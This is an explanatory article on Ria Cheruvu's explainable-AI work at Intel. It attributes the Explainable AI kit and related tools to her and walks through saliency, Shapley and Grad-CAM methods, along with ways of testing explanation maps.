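# Ria Cheruvu's work on explainable AI at Intel

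## Cheruvu's role at Intel and the explainability tools involved

Ria Cheruvu is an AI software architect who joined the chip maker Intel in 2018. Cheruvu worked there on AI ethics and explainable AI, and by 2023 mostly on generative AI. Explainable AI is the part of machine learning concerned with helping people understand why a model produced a particular output. In its documentation, Intel credits Cheruvu with one piece of software in this field, the Explainable AI kit. The kit is an open-source example that measures the quality of a dataset and draws heatmaps showing which parts of an image most affected a vision model's output. Intel has published two other explainability projects under almost the same name, so it is easy to credit Cheruvu with those by mistake.

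### Why neural networks are hard to explain

A programmer can find out why a conventional program rejected a payment by reading the rules it follows. A neural network has no such written rules. It has weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts gradually until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Anyone can print the weights, but a factory manager couldn't tell from them why the network flagged one piece of cloth as stained and passed the next. Accuracy figures don't explain the decision either, since a network can get its test images right for a bad reason, such as a background that happens to go with the label. The host of Intel's *Ethics in AI* (2023), a podcast episode with Cheruvu as the guest, recalled that as a software engineer, they could follow the path from input to output in ordinary code but not in machine learning.

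Deployment makes networks even harder to explain. To run a network on a shop camera or a factory computer, engineers often convert it into a format built for little besides computing outputs quickly. Some well-known explanation methods need gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a value inside the network changed slightly. The software that trained the network can compute gradients, but the deployed version generally cannot. As a result, the heatmap program documented in Intel's *CAM-Visualizer* (2023) offers a gradient-based method only for models in TensorFlow, a training framework, and users must rely on other methods for converted models.

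OpenVINO is Intel's open-source toolkit for the conversion. It takes trained models from TensorFlow, PyTorch and other frameworks and runs them efficiently on different hardware, including Intel's processors and graphics chips.

Explainability means giving people an understandable account of why a model produced an output, and interpretability is how far a person can understand the model's internal workings, though many practitioners use the two terms interchangeably. Software computes a post-hoc explanation for a trained model without changing the model. For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, a heatmap showing which regions most affected the output. A class activation map (CAM) is a saliency map built from the model's feature maps, the grids of numbers that its layers compute from the picture. An attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature, pixel or word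 raised or lowered a prediction. Developers may also publish a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose, assumptions, performance and limits.

White-box explanation methods need access to a model's internals, while black-box methods need only its inputs and outputs. Cheruvu made the same distinction in discussing attacks on AI systems on an early Intel podcast, explaining that a white-box attacker has the whole model, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and look at what comes back. According to OpenVINO, black-box methods are slow but work with any model, while white-box methods are fast but work only with particular kinds of model.

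### Cheruvu's posts at Intel

Cheruvu began at Intel as an intern in 2018. In the October 2023 podcast, Cheruvu recalled interviewing with three teams and picking the one that optimised deep learning for hardware, so Cheruvu's work there began with making networks run well rather than explaining them.

Cheruvu's next post was Lead Architect for AI Ethics in Intel's Internet of Things Group, according to the host of an undated episode of *What That Means*, another Intel podcast. In the episode, Cheruvu recalled starting as an intern about two years earlier and becoming a full-time employee that same year. Counting from 2018 puts the recording in 2020 or early 2021. The host listed Cheruvu's research areas as security, ethics, robotics and deep learning for connected devices, and the patents under way concerned AI security, ethics and the protection of intellectual property, but neither list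 included explainability.

*Ethical AI* (2023), a podcast episode from the consulting firm Metis Strategy, introduced Cheruvu on 23 February 2023 as AI Ethics Lead Architect in Intel's Network and Edge engineering group. The episode summary lists explainability first among the concerns of the work she was leading, ahead of fairness and trustworthiness. It also mentions the skills she looked for when hiring, so there was a team by then.

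Cheruvu's title had changed within five months. UXL Foundation's *Ria Cheruvu AI 2023* (2023), a speaker biography dated 17 July, gives it as "AI SW Lead Architect and AI Evangelist", with no mention of ethics. A software evangelist promotes a technology to developers who might use it. In October Cheruvu told the Intel podcast that she was working in the OpenVINO team, and that as an evangelist she made short demos and tutorials to help people grasp a model quickly and use it. Much of the work now concerned generative AI. Ethical and explainable AI tools had become part of her "path finding", Intel's term for exploratory work. None of these sources mentions a later post.

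### Three projects with similar names

| Project | Purpose | First release | What ties Cheruvu to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI kit | Worked example that measures data quality and draws saliency maps for an object detector | Undated; benchmarks from May and June 2023 | The README calls "Ria" its creator |
| Intel Explainable AI Tools (intel-xai-tools) | Python package with an Explainer and a Model Card Generator | 30 June, almost certainly 2022 | No credit by name; the README mentions only a "team" |
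| OpenVINO XAI | Library that produces saliency maps for OpenVINO, PyTorch and ONNX models | 11 July 2024 | None; the change log credits five other contributors |

The kit is one of nine "reference kits" that OpenVINO offers as starting points for developers. Others count people in queues or read industrial meters. The kit's README, the text file that introduces a software project, gives no release date. It includes benchmarks dated 29 May to 15 June 2023, but these time the detection model on various Intel machines, not the explanations, so the kit could have come out later.

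Intel's release list for the Python package gives days and months but not years. The first version, released on 30 June, contained only the Model Card Generator, and the Explainer followed on 15 November. Intel (2023) described both components on 10 February 2023, so the November release can't be later than 2022, and the June release was most likely in the same year. Intel distributes the package as "intel-xai", but the code itself uses the name "intel_ai_safety".

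The name is also ambiguous. On that February 2023 page, Intel used "Intel Explainable AI Tools" for a set of four programs, but only two of them, the Explainer and the Model Card Generator, make up the Python package. The other two, CAM-Visualizer and the OpenVINO Automatic Model Manifest Add-On, worked with OpenVINO models. The add-on writes a model card and a performance report. "Worked on Intel's explainable AI tools" could therefore refer to the package, either of the other two programs, or loosely to anything Intel made on the subject.

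OpenVINO XAI is the newest of the three. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its public repository as created on 28 May 2024. The OpenVINO project published a release candidate on 5 July, version 1.0.0 on 11 July and version 1.1.0 on 2 October. The maintainers archived the repository on 17 September 2025, making it read-only.

### Who built what

The best evidence concerns the kit. At the end of its README, the OpenVINO developers recommend an interview with "Ria, our evangelist and creator of the Explainable AI kit". They give only her first name, but they almost certainly mean Cheruvu, who was an evangelist on the OpenVINO team and gave interviews about explainable AI. The credit comes from the project's own documentation, which is about as direct a source as there is apart from the commit history.

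The "creator" credit is still only a single line, and it doesn't divide up the work. It can hardly mean that Cheruvu wrote all the software, since the kit relies on existing tools for its main steps. It uses Datumaro, an open-source dataset toolkit, for the quality measurements and software from the company Ultralytics for the YOLOv8 detection model. The credit most naturally means that Cheruvu designed the example and put it together, which fits the sort of short demo that she described as an evangelist's job.

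In the October 2023 podcast, Cheruvu said she had led a team developing a second tool, or possibly the same one. Asked how Intel was making models understandable to users, she mentioned a suite of explainability technologies, then said, "I led a team that was developing one of these for Intel Cno". "Cno" is evidently a transcription error, most likely for OpenVINO. The same transcript has "Open Veno" and "Open Vino" for OpenVINO, and Cheruvu was on the OpenVINO team at the time. The episode's page, Intel's *Ethics in AI*, has the recording but no second transcript to check against.

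Even if the word is OpenVINO, it identifies the platform, not the tool. Cheruvu did describe the tool's functions, which were analysis of a model's internal representations and saliency maps. CAM-Visualizer is a good match because it displays saliency maps and the activations of individual layers, and Intel built it around OpenVINO. Intel also distributed it through its catalogue of edge software. The timing fits too, since Intel's page for it is dated 10 February 2023, thirteen days before Metis Strategy presented Cheruvu as the leader of explainability work in the edge computing group. The kit is a weaker match because half of it is about data quality, which Cheruvu didn't mention when describing the tool.

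But this argument rests on resemblance, and the Explainer in the Python package is also a possible match. It draws heatmaps too, and its first release could display the hidden states of language models, which are also internal representations. It works with PyTorch and TensorFlow, so it is less likely to be the tool if the garbled word in Cheruvu's statement was "OpenVINO" than if it was something else. Intel does not name a developer in its text on CAM-Visualizer. Cheruvu's statement is good evidence that she led a team building an explainability tool at Intel, but it is not enough to identify the tool.

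The documentation for Intel's *OpenVINO™ Automatic Model Manifest Add-On* (2023) ends with a sample web server configuration file that still contains a file path starting with "/home/rcheruvu_nuc/". This looks like Cheruvu's user name on a NUC, a type of small desktop computer that Intel made. It suggests that somebody, quite possibly Cheruvu, set up or tested the tool's web dashboard on Cheruvu's machine. This is weak evidence of authorship, because the file deals with encrypted web connections rather than explanations or model cards, and people borrow each other's test machines.

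There is no comparable clue about who developed the Python package. Its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Intel® Explainable AI Tools*, directs bug reports to "the Intel Explainable AI Tools team" and names no individuals. Intel's overview of the package describes its two components without crediting anyone. Cheruvu was leading explainability work at Intel in the same months, so she may have been involved, but no source here documents it, and working on the same subject at the same company is not enough to list her as a developer.

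Cheruvu is not one of OpenVINO XAI's credited programmers. The library's change log, which the security company Safety reproduces in *Openvino-xai*, has an account name beside each change, and the names belong to five contributors: negvet, GalyaZalesskaya, sovrasov, goodsong81 and yunchu. Snyk, another security company, also counts five contributors in *openvino-xai* (2024). The log includes work in an earlier Intel repository, so it covers development before the public launch as well. It records who changed the code but not who planned or advised, so it can't rule out that kind of contribution by a colleague on the wider OpenVINO team.

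## Explaining an object detector with Cheruvu's kit

The Explainable AI kit is small enough to follow from start to finish. Its main part is a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines instructions with code the reader can run. The kit has two halves, quality measurements, which OpenVINO's developers call data explainability, and saliency maps, which they call model explainability. It makes sense to pair them, because a model that misses every motorcycle may have been trained on images with hardly any, and no saliency map would reveal that.

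### The video and the question

The kit comes with one sample video, Cars-FHD.mov, and covers one use case, digital transportation. Its vision model is an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An image classifier, by contrast, gives one label to a whole picture. For a traffic video, the natural question is why the detector put a particular box in a particular frame.

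In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) call an answer to that kind of question a "local explanation", and give the example "Why was this example classified as a car?" A global explanation covers the model's logic as a whole. Saliency maps are local, so a sensible map for one car in daylight is no evidence of how the detector treats lorries at night. One video can't cover every case, and anyone with a different camera or road would have to repeat the exercise on their own footage.

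### Checking the data with Datumaro

In the first half of the kit, the user runs Datumaro on what the developers call "a short data section". They don't say in the README whether this data comes from the video or from a labelled training set. This matters because flaws in training data can help explain what a model learned, while flaws in the video only affect the input. The developers also don't list the quality metrics, but they say the kit covers only a few and refer users to Datumaro's tutorials for the rest.

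According to Datumaro's *Refine*, the validator detects 22 kinds of anomaly and grades them as information, warnings or errors. Datumaro's *Validate Dataset To Detect Anomalies* applies it to 5,000 images from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, with 78,647 annotations marking the objects in them. The validator reported 36,782 errors. All but one were harmless and arose because the annotations used an attribute that the dataset's metadata didn't define. The remaining error was a box with a height of 0.86. Datumaro labels this error "NegativeLength", although 0.86 isn't negative, so the check presumably rejects any box less than one pixel tall.

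The developers then defined the attribute and deleted the box. The errors fell to zero, but the warnings rose from 122 to 347. All 225 new warnings concerned attributes, which the validator could now check. The number of problems is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's quality, and the user has to read what they are.

Some of the original 122 warnings would matter a good deal for a traffic detector. Nine classes had fewer than 100 examples each, and 48 images had no annotations at all. Five boxes had very unusual shapes, including a car box about 29 times as wide as it was tall, compared with an average ratio of 1.67 for cars. That box could be a slip of the mouse or could enclose a whole row of parked cars, and somebody has to look at the picture to find out. Datumaro's *Level 7* warns that imbalances between categories arise naturally and that annotators may label things inconsistently.

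A wrong label is harder to catch. If an annotator marks a van as a car but draws the box well, the label is valid and the shape is ordinary, so the validator has little evidence of a mistake. Datumaro's *Noisy label detection for detection tasks from training loss dynamics statistics* demonstrates a different approach with photographs of dice. The developers took 125 training images containing 952 boxes and deliberately changed the label of one box in each of four images. They then trained a detector and tracked the loss for each box, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. A wrong label conflicts with the other examples, so its loss tends to stay high. The developers had altered three of the four boxes that the software ranked as most suspicious.

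The result is promising, but the test was tiny, and the developers already knew there were four errors to look for. The method also needs a training run, which the kit's instructions don't include, so a user who suspects wrong labels would have to do that separately.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a dataset built from every frame may contain one slow car hundreds of times. If near-copies end up in both the training set and the test set, the test score will be too high. Datumaro has a filter that removes near-duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes that are alike for similar images. But if the user requests more images than remain after the removal, Datumaro adds back enough of the removed images to reach that number.

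### Running YOLOv8 through OpenVINO

The detector in the kit is YOLOv8, which finds all the objects in an image in a single pass through the network. To run it through OpenVINO, a developer first exports the model to OpenVINO's file format. Intel explains the process in a tutorial for another reference kit, which counts people in queues. The tutorial's export command stores the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) and fixes the size of the input image. The developer then quantises the model, replacing most of its numbers with 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory and computation. Quantisation requires sample images, which Intel says should resemble the original training data.

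Conversion can make a model much faster. On Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors, Lenovo Press measured up to about 14 times the throughput for the largest YOLOv8 model after it was converted.

But conversion and quantisation can change the model's outputs slightly, and Intel warns of a small drop in accuracy after quantisation. A distant car that only just passed the confidence threshold in the original model may fall below it in the new one. In a YOLOv8 tutorial, OpenVINO's developers therefore measure accuracy before conversion, after conversion and after quantisation. Similarly, a heatmap of the original model may not apply to the version that runs on the camera. The kit avoids part of this problem by drawing its maps with the OpenVINO version of the detector.

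### Saliency by masking

OpenVINO's *Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends methods such as saliency maps for catching models that rely on irrelevant features. When the detector draws a box around a car, the user hopes to see the map's warmest colours on the car itself. A map centred on the road surface suggests that the detector has learned to associate cars with tarmac. Such a detector might do well on this video but miss a car parked on grass.

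The developers don't name their saliency method in the README. They may have used a feature of the Ultralytics software, which the kit uses for this step. According to Ultralytics' *All you need to know about explainable AI*, its YOLO models can save a heatmap similar to a class activation map when the user turns on the "visualize" option, but the developers don't mention that option in the README.

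Masking is a general way to make a saliency map, and the easiest to follow by hand. It needs no gradients, so it also works on a converted model. The user hides parts of the image, runs the model on what is left and records its score for the class in question. After repeating this with many masks, the user averages the scores for each region of the image, counting only the masks that left that region visible. A high average means the model tends to give the class a high score when that region is visible.

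Suppose an image has four cells, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. The model runs four times, each time with two cells visible.

| Visible cells | Hidden cells | Score for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C and D | 0.8 |
| C and D | A and B | 0.1 |
| A and C | B and D | 0.7 |
| B and D | A and C | 0.2 |

Each cell is visible in two of the four runs, so its saliency is the average of two scores:

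- A: (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75
- B: (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5
- C: (0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.4
- D: (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15

In general, if s_k is the score with mask k, and m_k(i) is 1 when that mask keeps region i visible and 0 when it hides it, then the saliency of region i is

S(i) = Σ_k m_k(i) s_k / Σ_k m_k(i).

Cell A has the highest value, so the car is probably there. The four values add up to 1.8, so they aren't shares of a whole, and B's 0.5 doesn't mean that B supplies half of the evidence. Most of B's average comes from the run in which A was also visible. When B appeared without A, the score was only 0.2. With so few masks, a region can look important because it was visible alongside one that matters, which is one reason why real maps need many random masks on a finer grid.

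A grey patch over a car has sharp edges that may not have appeared in the model's training data, so the score may drop because the image looks unusual, not because the hidden part mattered. Adding more masks won't fix this. A warm area over the road in a saliency map is therefore a reason to investigate further, using existing tests for saliency maps.

### From one score to a list of boxes

The four-cell example only works for a model that returns a single score for "car", as a classifier does. A detector returns a list of boxes, and the list changes with every mask. Some boxes shift or disappear, and the detector may add new ones. If the user recorded only the highest "car" score in the frame, a second car on the far side of the road could keep that score high while the mask completely covered the first, and the map would then explain the wrong car.

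The user therefore has to pick one box from the unmasked image as the target and measure how well the detector recovers it under each mask. One simple way is to multiply each new box's overlap with the target (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) by its score for the target's class. The highest product becomes the score for that mask. Suppose the target is a car, and under one mask the detector finds a car box with an overlap of 0.8 and a score of 0.75, and another car elsewhere with a score of 0.95 but no overlap. The products are 0.6 and 0, so the user records 0.6. If no box overlaps the target, the mask's score is 0. The averaging then works as before.

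This requires more from the detector than an image with its boxes drawn on it. XAITK's *Saliency on Serialized Detections*, a tutorial for another open-source explainability package, specifies that each predicted box should come with either a score or separate class probabilities. Methods for classifiers also can't be applied to detectors unchanged. OpenVINO XAI, the separate Intel library, includes a masking method named RISE, but its README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists RISE only under classification. For detectors, it lists a different black-box method, AISEDetection.

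### The speed benchmark

The last part of the kit's instructions covers speed. Intel's engineers timed YOLOv8m, the medium-sized version of the detector, on 640-by-640-pixel images, one at a time, at FP16 and INT8 precision. They used OpenVINO 2023.0 and hardware from mid-2023 or earlier, ranging from a 15-watt Core i3 to a 350-watt Xeon server processor with 56 cores. Users can time their own machines with benchmark_app, which runs the model for 30 seconds.

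The README describes this set-up in detail but gives no results. Intel's queue-management tutorial does give results for the same model and OpenVINO version, on a Xeon of the same generation as the 56-core one. Both documents contain the same test command, so the results may well come from the same round of testing, but Intel doesn't confirm this.

| Number format | Images per second | Time per image |
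|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 252 | 7.94 ms |
| INT8 | 195 | 10.19 ms |

Intel concludes from these figures that INT8 gives the highest throughput, but FP16 is faster in the figures. Somebody most likely swapped the labels. In a course on a newer YOLO model, Ultralytics teaches that INT8 is the format that speeds up Intel processors, while FP16 brings no gain on most of them. An error in a single number is less likely, because the two figures in each row are consistent with a processor working on two images at once. Until Intel corrects the page, it is safer to say that the detector took roughly 8 to 10 milliseconds per image and leave open which format was faster.

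None of this shows whether the saliency maps are right. The test command specifies a model, a device, a preference for quick responses and a duration, but it doesn't draw or check a heatmap. A detector that identifies cars by detecting tarmac would get the same timings as one that identifies them by their appearance.

The timings do help to estimate how long masking would take, since each mask requires another run of the detector. At 8 to 10 milliseconds per run, a thousand masks would take 8 to 10 seconds for one box in one frame. One second of video at 30 frames per second would take four or five minutes. That is fast enough for examining a few puzzling frames after the event, but too slow for a live camera.

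## Choosing an explanation method and testing the result

Masking is one way to explain a vision model, but it is slow, and a faster method is often available. The choice depends on the type of data, how much of the model the practitioner can still access, and how many extra runs they can afford. Intel's tools cover these common cases:

| Data and access | Method | Tool | Cost of one explanation |
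|---|---|---|---|
| Text, predictions only | Shapley attributions | Intel Explainable AI Tools | Many runs, more for longer inputs |
| Image classifier still in PyTorch or TensorFlow | Gradient-weighted CAM | Intel Explainable AI Tools | One run forwards and one backwards |
| Converted image classifier with a standard design | Recipro-CAM | OpenVINO XAI | One run, plus repeats of the last layers |
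| Any other image classifier | AISE or RISE | OpenVINO XAI | 120–500 runs or 1,000–10,000 runs |
| Object detector, one box | AISEDetection | OpenVINO XAI | 60–250 runs |

The run counts for the last three rows come from OpenVINO's user guide. The YOLOv8 detector in Intel's benchmark takes 8 to 10 milliseconds per run. At that speed, AISEDetection would need between half a second and two and a half seconds per box. It needs fewer runs than random masking because it uses the results of earlier masks to choose the next ones.

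### Shapley attributions for tables and text

The Explainer in Intel Explainable AI Tools computes attributions for table columns, words and pixels. The code in Intel's *Explaining Custom NN NewsGroups Classification Using the Attributions Explainer* shows that it uses the Partition Explainer from SHAP, an open-source library, for text. For tables, Intel added ShapUI, an interface that compares "impact scores" for each record, according to Intel's *Releases*. SHAP builds on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output.

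Let v(S) be the output when the model has only the features in set S, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over every order of adding the features.

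Suppose a model's output is 0.2 with neither of two features, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.8 with both. If A is added first, it contributes 0.3 and B then contributes another 0.3. If B is added first, it contributes 0.1 and A then contributes 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives A an attribution of (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4 and B an attribution of (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. These add up to 0.6, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither.

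Separately, the two features add 0.3 and 0.1, so the remaining 0.2 comes from having both. The formula assigns half of that 0.2 to each feature. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model determines how the 0.2 should be divided.

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations, and a newsgroup post may contain hundreds of words. The Partition Explainer avoids this calculation by arranging the words in nested groups and dividing the credit between groups, then within them. The results are Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but depend on the grouping. With only two features, Owen and Shapley values are the same.

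Intel's text example trains a small network to sort posts from five newsgroups, on subjects such as motorcycles and space, then explains how it classified two of the posts. The explainer needs only a function that turns text into class probabilities, so this is a black-box method. The published notebook will likely fail with an error partway through, because the code for the later charts uses "shap" and "shap_values" without defining them.

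To attribute an image model's predictions to pixels, the package offers SHAP's deep and gradient explainers, which work only with the model in its training framework. Intel's *Explaining Custom CNN MNIST Classification Using the Attributions Explainer* applies them to a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one pass through the training data, the network misclassified 10% of the 4s as 9s and 7.4% of the 9s as 4s. Intel's developers examined six of the misclassified 4s and concluded that the network relied on the top of the digit. They also concluded that some of these 4s had closed tops, which raised the score for 9.

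This explanation is plausible, but the developers didn't test it. They could easily have erased a few pixels to open the tops and seen whether the network's prediction changed. The attributions also depend on the 100 test images that the developers supplied as a reference for "missing" pixels, and a different reference would give somewhat different numbers.

### Class activation maps with gradients

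Practitioners who still have an image classifier in its training framework can use gradient-weighted CAM, or Grad-CAM. It starts from the feature maps of a late layer and gives each one a weight for the class in question:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

Here y is the score for the class, A_k(i,j) is the value of feature map k at position (i,j), and Z is the number of positions. The weight is the average gradient, so it is large if strengthening that feature map would raise the class score. The heatmap adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

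L(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i,j))

If two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1, a position where their values are 0.5 and 0.3 gets 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. A position with values of 0.1 and 0.6 gets −0.4, which the combined map shows as zero because it is negative. The software then enlarges the map to fit the image. A 7-by-7 map of a 224-by-224-pixel image has only one value for each 32-by-32-pixel block, which is enough detail to locate a dog's head but too little to locate an eyelash.

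The package uses this method for TensorFlow models and a variant, XGradCAM, for PyTorch models. XGradCAM gives more weight to gradients at positions where the feature map is strongly active. Intel's *Explaining ResNet50 ImageNet Classification Using the CAM Explainer* describes XGradCAM as the state of the art but doesn't compare it with anything. Its example uses a photograph of a dog and a cat, and the user requests the "tabby cat" map by class number. If the user doesn't give a number, the software explains the highest-scoring class, which might be the dog.

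CAM-Visualizer, Intel's older heatmap program, has two methods for converted classifiers. Score-CAM masks the image with each of the model's feature maps and weights each map by the resulting class score. Simple-CAM averages the activations in a layer. Intel describes Simple-CAM as faster but lower in quality. It can't draw separate maps for different classes, so in the cat-and-dog photograph it would draw the same map for both animals.

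### Recipro-CAM and the black-box fallback

Recipro-CAM can explain a particular class without gradients. The software runs the image through the network once, up to a late layer. If that layer's feature maps measure 7 by 7, the software keeps the values at one position, sets those at the other 48 to zero and runs only the remaining layers. It uses the resulting class score as the saliency of that position, then does the same for each of the other positions. The remaining layers are usually a small part of the network, so OpenVINO counts the whole procedure as roughly one full run.

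Recipro-CAM's weakness is that it tests each position alone. In the two-feature example, this would be like measuring the 0.5 for A and the 0.3 for B, but not the 0.8 for both. If a network recognises a bicycle only when it detects two wheels, neither wheel may score highly by itself.

OpenVINO XAI's automatic mode first tries a white-box method, which for ordinary image classifiers is Recipro-CAM. This method adds a branch to the network that outputs a saliency map along with the prediction. If the white-box method fails to run, the software switches to a black-box method, AISE by default. It doesn't check the quality of the white-box map, so a user who doubts the map has to select black-box mode manually.

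Users may well prefer a black-box method for object detectors. The white-box method, DetClassProbabilityMap, needs only one run of the model, but it draws one map per class rather than one per box. The developers also warn that activations in many detectors shift towards the centre of the object as they pass through the network. This is a serious problem for anyone checking whether a traffic detector relies on the road surface, because the shift could move the map's warm colours from the tarmac onto the car. AISEDetection, the black-box method, works on the input image rather than the activations and explains one box at a time.

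The slower methods can also show finer detail. In one of OpenVINO's examples, RISE showed that some grass around a cheetah contributed to the "cheetah" score. The developers thought this made sense, since the model had probably learned to associate cheetahs with grass. Relying on the grass could also be a harmful shortcut, like recognising cars by the tarmac.

### Model cards for the model as a whole

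Intel's Model Card Generator describes a model's overall performance and doesn't explain individual predictions. It divides the report into model details, model parameters, quantitative analysis and considerations. The considerations section covers intended users, uses, limitations, trade-offs and ethical risks. The developer writes this section by hand, so its reliability depends on the developer's candor.

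The quantitative part can reveal problems that no heatmap would. Intel's example uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal cases from Florida with scores for each defendant's risk of reoffending. It calculates accuracy, a confusion matrix and fairness measures at score thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, first for all defendants and then by race. A model could have good overall accuracy and still wrongly label one group as high-risk much more often than another.

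Later versions also accept results as a spreadsheet file and plot them by threshold and by group. Hugging Face's *Model Card Generator Interface* (2024) presents the web form for this. Its author thanks three colleagues for their contributions, but Cheruvu is not among them.

### Testing a map by deletion

A saliency map can look sensible and still be misleading. In one tutorial, OpenVINO's developers examine eight mistakes that a classifier made with high confidence on photographs of dogs. It labelled a dingo as a Chihuahua with 93% confidence, and a Rhodesian ridgeback with shadows across its coat as a dalmatian with 98% confidence. The developers conclude from the saliency maps that the model is well trained and that the photographs caused the errors.

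But the tutorial's code prepares the images incorrectly. It subtracts the standard deviation of the pixel values and divides by the mean, instead of subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The network receives images with the wrong brightness and roughly half the intended contrast, which may have caused some of the mistakes. The maps couldn't reveal this, since the software made them from the same faulty images. Intel's troubleshooting advice for CAM-Visualizer sensibly starts with preprocessing.

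Deletion tests a saliency map against the model's behaviour. The user removes pixels in order from most to least salient and records the class score at each step. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better.

Suppose the score is 0.9 on the full image, then 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as the user removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. Taking the average of the two scores at the ends of each step, the area is

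0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.2875, or about 0.29.

If the user removes pixels in random order and gets 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the area is

0.25 × (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.15) = 0.4875, or about 0.49.

The map does much better than chance here. Without the random order for comparison, it would be hard to tell whether 0.29 was good, because the area also depends on the model's initial confidence and how easily any damage to the input changes its output.

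OpenVINO XAI can run this test and its opposite, insertion, which adds the most salient pixels first and gives a higher score the faster the model's confidence rises. Each test takes 30 runs by default. The user guide's sample code swaps the labels, printing the deletion score as "Insertion" and the insertion score as "Deletion". With the guide's sample values, a good map that scores 0.43 on insertion and 0.09 on deletion would look like a bad one.

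OpenVINO's developers compared their methods on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are the results for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with scores multiplied by 100. The pointing game score is the percentage of saliency maps whose most salient pixel falls inside the box annotators drew around the object.

| Method | Full runs | Pointing game (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
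|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipro-CAM | about 1 | 89.5 | 33.9 | 5.9 |
| Activation map | 1 | 87.0 | 36.3 | 10.5 |
| AISE | 60 | 72.0 | 22.5 | 12.4 |
| RISE | 2,000 | 87.0 | 34.6 | 7.1 |

Recipro-CAM performs very well for the amount of computing it uses, beating RISE on deletion with a tiny fraction of the computation. But the activation map, which averages feature maps and ignores the class, has the best insertion score. Many ImageNet photographs have one obvious subject, so a map that highlights whatever stands out can score well without explaining the network's decision. On a small transformer, a different type of network, the activation map's pointing score fell to 56.6, while the transformer version of Recipro-CAM scored 89.9.

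The comparison is somewhat unfair to AISE and RISE, which the developers ran at their fastest and least accurate settings, and it has no random baseline. The safest course for a practitioner is to run deletion on their own model and images and compare the result with deletion in a random order. For the YOLOv8 detector, 30 steps would take about a quarter of a second, and the score at each step could be the best match to the target box. Like masking, however, deletion leaves holes that can themselves lower the score.

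### Randomising the model

A saliency map may also reflect the picture more than the model. Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A map that explains what a network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. They made this replacement in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, layer by layer from output to input. At each stage, they redrew the maps and measured their similarity to the originals.

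Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, hardly changed while the higher layers were random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The team also trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Some methods still produced maps for them much like those for properly trained networks.

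The results are reassuring for Intel's TensorFlow module, which uses Grad-CAM. They don't cover XGradCAM, Recipro-CAM or AISE, which researchers developed later.

Other researchers soon disputed how much the tests prove. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replying to a companion paper by the same team, argued that attributions from trained and random networks looked similar under one method, integrated gradients, because the comparison ignored the sign of attributions and counted pixels whose attribution was zero by design. Once they corrected for both, the two networks' attributions were uncorrelated. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), attributed the test results to the choice of tasks. If an image shows only a digit on a black background, two very different networks may both have to use the digit, so similar maps could be correct for both.

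Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative explanation maps can easily score well on the randomisation test. They also found that strongly active feature maps tend to keep their influence after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good explanation shouldn't change completely. These replies make it hard to rank methods by this test. It is still a bad sign if an explanation map stays the same however much of the network is random, but a change in the map doesn't show that it is better than noise.

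More recent work has not settled the matter. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bamberg, Keak (2026) tested Grad-CAM and LIME on ResNet-18. LIME hides segments of an image and fits a simple model to the responses. Keak measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped with the correct regions, adjusting the measure so that coarse heatmaps and sharp segments could be compared fairly. Both methods highlighted regions such as the faces of mammals.

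This is modest evidence, and it concerns location rather than faithfulness to the model. If a classifier relied on grass to recognise cheetahs, a faithful map would highlight the grass and score lower for it. The pointing game has the same flaw. Deletion is the better test for finding shortcuts because it doesn't assume that the model uses the same parts of the image a person would.

### Which tools Intel still maintains

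Intel no longer maintains OpenVINO XAI. In its *EOL notice*, Intel says it will not provide bug fixes, updates or new releases, and advises anyone who still needs the library to make their own copy of the code. This is easy to miss because the download page on PyPI, the main Python package index, still offered version 1.1.0 without a warning in November 2026. The description there includes a promise of support for language models in "upcoming releases". Recipro-CAM is also available in OpenVINO Training Extensions, a separate toolkit for training vision models, according to OpenVINO's documentation.

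Intel appears to have abandoned CAM-Visualizer, although it has not announced this. The product page dates from February 2023, still lists version 1.0.0 and specifies OpenVINO 2022.1.

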